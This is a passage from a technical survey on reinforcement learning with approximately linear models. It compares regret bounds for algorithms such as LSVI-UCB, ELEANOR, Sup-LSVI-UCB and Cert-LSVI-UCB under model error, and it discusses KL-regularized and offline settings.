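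Under this assumption, model error enters the targets at every step. The estimated value of the next state lies between 0 and H, so an error of ε in the transition probabilities can shift its average by Hε. The reward adds another ε. Each target is therefore off from linear by about Hε, which is H times the error that a bandit learner would face. To remain optimistic, the bonus at each step has to include a term for this error that grows like √k after k episodes, just as the corrected LinUCB bonus does. The average of √k·w over the visited actions is about √d, so each step contributes a loss of about Hε√d. There are H steps, and the expected result is

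√d·H²·ε per episode.

The published bound for LSVI-UCB is worse than the calculation above. In the comparison by Vial and colleagues, the term is d·H²·ε per episode, times the square root of a logarithm. With d = 100, H = 10 and ε = 0.0002, that is 2 out of a possible 10 before the logarithmic factor, instead of 0.2. The extra √d may come from the problem itself or only from the proof.

The extra factor of √d in the earlier bound comes from the proof, which bounds the combined effect of k model errors of size ε by adding up the contribution of each visit separately. The sizes of these contributions, measured through G⁻¹, sum to at most ε√(dk), because the squared uncertainties of the k visited actions sum to at most d. The projection bound of Zanette and colleagues treats the errors as a single vector and gives ε√k. Since bandits are a special case of reinforcement learning, a factor of √d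 in the loss is the best possible, so the later algorithms match the lower bound's dependence on d.

### Measuring the error through the Bellman update

Zanette and colleagues also changed the error to measure how far the Bellman update can push a linear function out of the linear class. The Bellman update turns a guess for the Q-function at the next step into one for the current step by adding the immediate reward to the average, over next states, of the highest guessed value there. This is a natural measure because value iteration repeats the update and fits a linear function to each result.

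The inherent Bellman error, ε_B, measures how far the Bellman update of a linear value function can be from linear. Each linear guess at the next step's values has an error, which is the largest gap, over all state-action pairs, between the guess's Bellman update and the linear function closest to that update. ε_B is the largest such error over all steps and all linear guesses whose values lie within a fixed range.

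If ε_B is zero, rewards are linear in the features, because updating a guess of zero gives the reward. Every linear MDP has ε_B = 0, but so do some other problems. A linear MDP requires the average of every function of the next state to be linear in the features, while ε_B = 0 requires this only for functions that are the maximum of a linear guess over actions.

The condition also differs from the one in the planning results, which requires the Q-functions of all policies to be linear. In two small problems that show this, the first move leads left or right, and the only feature at the first step is a constant.

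- Both rooms have the same two doors, with features 0 and 1 and rewards 0 and 1. Whatever the linear guess, the highest value is the same in the two rooms, so its update is constant and ε_B = 0. But a policy that picks the good door only in the left room makes the first move worth 1 to the left and 0 to the right. A constant cannot fit this.
- Each room has one door, with feature 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and neither door pays anything. All policies have a value of zero, which is linear. But the guess that assigns the right door a value of 1 has an update of 0 for one move and 1 for the other, so the best constant is off by 1/2.

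A designer who knows that one condition holds therefore cannot assume the other.

The usual exploration bonus does not work when model error is measured by the inherent Bellman error. The bonus is the square root of a quadratic function of the features, so adding it to a linear value estimate produces a function outside the linear class. The inherent Bellman error does not bound the error from updating such a function, and that error can grow by a constant factor at every step. LSVI-UCB avoids this only because, in a linear MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the features.

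ELEANOR, by Zanette and colleagues, uses only linear value estimates. At each step, the coefficients may differ from the least-squares fit within an ellipsoid whose radius includes a term √k·ε_B for model error. Changing the coefficients at a late step changes the targets at all earlier steps, so the algorithm chooses all H sets of coefficients together to maximise the predicted value of the starting state. Its estimate is therefore optimistic at the starting state, which is enough for its regret bound, but may be too low in states later in the episode.

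If all values lie between −1 and 1 and every step has d features, the regret over K episodes is of order

dH√K + H√d·ε_B·K,

up to logarithms. Zanette and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so both terms have the right dependence on d and H. Applied to an approximately linear MDP with rewards up to 1 per step, where ε_B is about Hε, the second term becomes the √d·H²·ε per episode of the calculation above. With a single step, the algorithm reduces to LinUCB with the corrected bonus.

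The learning term is also smaller than LSVI-UCB's, by another factor of √d. Both algorithms fit targets that depend on their own estimates, so the analysis must cover every value function those estimates could produce. LSVI-UCB adds bonuses to its linear functions, which makes the class of possible value functions larger and increases its learning term.

ELEANOR has practical drawbacks because it needs ε_B as an input, and Zanette and colleagues knew of no efficient way to solve its optimisation problem when there is more than one step. They regarded this as a gap to fill, not a fundamental barrier. The theorem shows how many episodes are enough, but it does not provide a program that practitioners can run on large problems.

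### Learning without knowing ε

Sup-LSVI-UCB, an algorithm by Vial and colleagues, runs efficiently and does not take ε as an input. Its loss from model error is of order √d·H²·ε per episode, up to logarithms. This improves on the bound for LSVI-UCB by a factor of √d, under the same assumption that the MDP is approximately linear.

It runs SupLinUCB, which fits a separate regression for each level of precision, at every step of the horizon. A horizon of more than one step creates two new problems.

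The first is that exploring an uncertain action conflicts with optimism. The learner needs an estimate of the state's value to use as a target for the previous step. The uncertain action it is about to try may have a low estimate, which would discourage the learner from returning to the state and finishing the exploration. So the algorithm instead uses the value of the best action from the previous level, plus an allowance for that level's uncertainty.

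The second problem is a technical one: the proof has to cover every value function the algorithm could produce. The rules for exploring and dropping actions make these functions discontinuous, because a tiny change in the coefficients can change which action survives. Vial and colleagues round all the coefficients to a fixed grid, which leaves only finitely many possible functions. The rounding acts like a small additional model error.

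Their bound has a learning term of order √(d³H⁴K), the same as LSVI-UCB's. The model-error term reaches the same size after about d²/ε² episodes, whatever the horizon. With d = 100 and ε = 0.0002, that is 250 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ELEANOR the figure is d/ε², or 2.5 billion. By this worst-case analysis, an error this small would rarely be the main concern, although actual learning may be much faster than the bound guarantees.

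The algorithm can also run indefinitely with a fixed amount of memory. The user picks a tolerance, and at each step the algorithm stops storing new data once its precision there matches the tolerance. The loss per episode is then about √d·H² times the larger of ε and the tolerance. Without a fixed tolerance, the logarithms in the loss bound grow with K, so the bound per episode slowly rises.

Another approach is to run several copies of an algorithm, each with a different guess for ε, and let a master algorithm choose among them, as Foster and colleagues did for bandits. According to Vial and colleagues, the only explicit results of this kind for problems with many steps used ELEANOR for the copies, so they have the same computational problem as ELEANOR.

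### Regret that stops growing

If the best action in every state is better than the others by at least Δ, a sufficiently small ε should do no lasting harm, as in bandits. *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* proves this for approximately linear MDPs. When ε is below roughly Δ/(√d·H²), its algorithm has a total regret of order

d³H⁵/Δ

with high probability, however many episodes it plays. It needs neither ε nor Δ as an input. For H = 1 the condition on ε is the bandit threshold Δ/√d.

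With d = 10, H = 5 and Δ = 0.1, ε has to be below about 0.0013, and the bound on total regret is 31 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner can lose at most 5 per episode, so the bound is uninformative until the learner has played more than six million episodes. As with the bandit version, the result shows that the learner eventually stops losing but doesn't give a useful estimate of when.

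The algorithm, Cert-LSVI-UCB, adds a check to the method of Vial and colleagues. At each level of precision, it computes an interval for the value of the current state. If the model were exact, all these intervals would contain the true value with high probability, so they would overlap. If a new interval does not overlap the earlier ones, the algorithm treats that level as corrupted by model error or bad luck. It then returns to the best action from the previous level and leaves the observation out of its data. When ε is small, this happens only at fine levels of precision, after the algorithm has already learned a good deal.

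The bandit proof cannot simply be applied H times, because it relies on every round with a loss below Δ having zero loss. In an episode with several steps, a policy can make a large mistake and still have a tiny expected loss. For example, if a policy makes an error that costs 0.5 in a state that one episode in a thousand reaches, its expected loss is 0.0005, which can be far below Δ even though the policy is not optimal. The reinforcement learning proof therefore bounds the total expected loss by a constant times the total cost of the mistakes that actually happen, plus a term of order H².

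The bound holds with high probability. The bound on average regret, which includes the rare runs where the first bound fails, is of order d³H⁵·(log K)/Δ, so it still grows with the number of episodes K, as in bandits.

How small ε must be is less clear in reinforcement learning than in bandits. The threshold from the lower bound of Du and colleagues, Δ√(H/d), is H^2.5 times larger than the threshold from the upper bound, Δ/(√d·H²), or about 300 times larger for H = 10. The upper bound also uses a stricter measure of error than the lower bound, so the real gap may be larger or smaller than this factor by an unknown amount.

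### Staying close to a reference policy

Some applications require a trade-off between reward and other goals. Developers who fine-tune a language model on human feedback, for example, usually penalise it for moving far from the original model. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how model error affects learning with such a penalty.

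The objective is the reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by e to the power η times its reward (or its Q-value, when there are more steps), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two actions have rewards 0.5 and 0.4, the reference policy plays each half the time, and η = 10, the best policy plays the first with probability 73%.

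This policy changes smoothly with the rewards, so a small reward error reduces its performance much less than that of a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose both actions have a true reward of 0.5 and the model predicts 0.51 and 0.49, so ε = 0.01. The learner plays the first action 55% of the time, and its penalised objective is only 0.0005 below the best. If the errors were ten times smaller, the loss would be a hundred times smaller. A quadratic bound of this kind is one of the two main steps in the proofs of Hong and colleagues.

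This result uses a different performance measure and does not improve on earlier results under the old one. In the first example, the best penalised policy still plays the worse action 27% of the time and loses 0.027 of reward, which further learning cannot recover. As η grows, the penalty weakens, and for a given error the quadratic bound eventually becomes worse than the ordinary 2ε.

For problems with many steps, the condition on the model resembles the inherent Bellman error, but it applies to a Bellman update that includes the penalty. It requires the linear class to fit only the updates of estimates that the algorithm actually forms, whereas a small inherent Bellman error requires it to fit the updates of every linear guess, including many that no run would produce. The algorithm's condition is weaker, but it depends on the algorithm's own data, so nobody can check it beforehand.

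The error is still the largest gap over all states and actions. Hong and colleagues contrast this with a condition by Li and Yang (2024), which limits the error only in the states and actions that the relevant policies visit. For example, if a robot's model is wrong by 0.5 in a room that no sensible policy enters, the maximum error is at least 0.5, but the average error along any sensible route may be close to zero.

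Hong and colleagues prove a direct regret bound for contextual bandits. Their theorem for problems with many steps also assumes that the confidence sets are valid and that the sum of the uncertainties is bounded. In both cases, setting the algorithm's bonus requires knowing the size of the model error.

The table compares the methods for planning and exploration, omitting constants and logarithms. Rewards are at most 1 per step, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. For ELEANOR, ε_B is in the same units as the rewards.

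| Method | Access | What must be nearly linear | Loss from model error | Must know ε? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration with optimal design (Lattimore and colleagues) | Simulator, any state | Q-functions of all policies | ε√d/(1 − γ)², every state | No, a target accuracy is enough |
| Cautious policy iteration (Weisz and colleagues) | Simulator, visited states | Q-functions of all policies | ε√d/(1 − γ), starting state | An upper bound, for the threshold |
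| LSVI-UCB (Jin and colleagues) | Episodes | Rewards and transitions | ε·d·H² per episode | Yes |
| ELEANOR (Zanette and colleagues) | Episodes | Bellman updates of linear functions | ε_B·√d·H per episode | Yes |
| Sup-LSVI-UCB (Vial and colleagues) | Episodes | Rewards and transitions | ε√d·H² per episode | No |
| Cert-LSVI-UCB (*Achieving Constant Regret*) | Episodes | Rewards and transitions, with ε below Δ/(√d·H²) | None in the long run; total regret d³H⁵/Δ | No |
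| Optimistic learning with a KL penalty (Hong and colleagues) | Episodes | Penalised Bellman updates of the algorithm's own estimates | Measured on the penalised objective | Yes |

### When the learner cannot collect new data

All these methods correct large errors by trying the actions they overrate. A hospital that wants to improve its treatment rules from old patient records cannot do that. The projection bound still applies, so after k records the model error shifts the prediction at an action by at most ε√k·w. But w need not shrink at the actions that matter.

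In the one-feature example from the discussion of least squares, after 10,000 rounds the learner predicted 0.5 for a new action whose true reward was zero, and a few plays corrected the mistake. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot try the action, so its prediction stays at 0.5. With 40,000 records of the same kind instead of 10,000, the prediction would be 0.8.

The safer rule in this situation is to subtract the uncertainty instead of adding it. For the new action, ε√k·w is about 0.71 with 10,000 records, so its score is −0.21 even before the learner allows for noise. With 40,000 records the score is −0.09. The learner then prefers any alternative that the records show to be worth more than zero. The drawback is that it also passes over new actions that are good, because it cannot distinguish good new actions from bad ones using the records. It also has to know ε, since the correction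 depends on it and the learner will receive no further rewards that could show its guess was too low.

An overrated action does more harm when a problem has several steps. Value iteration uses the highest estimate at each step to set the target for the step before, so overrating one action that the data barely cover can raise the estimated value of every path that leads to it.
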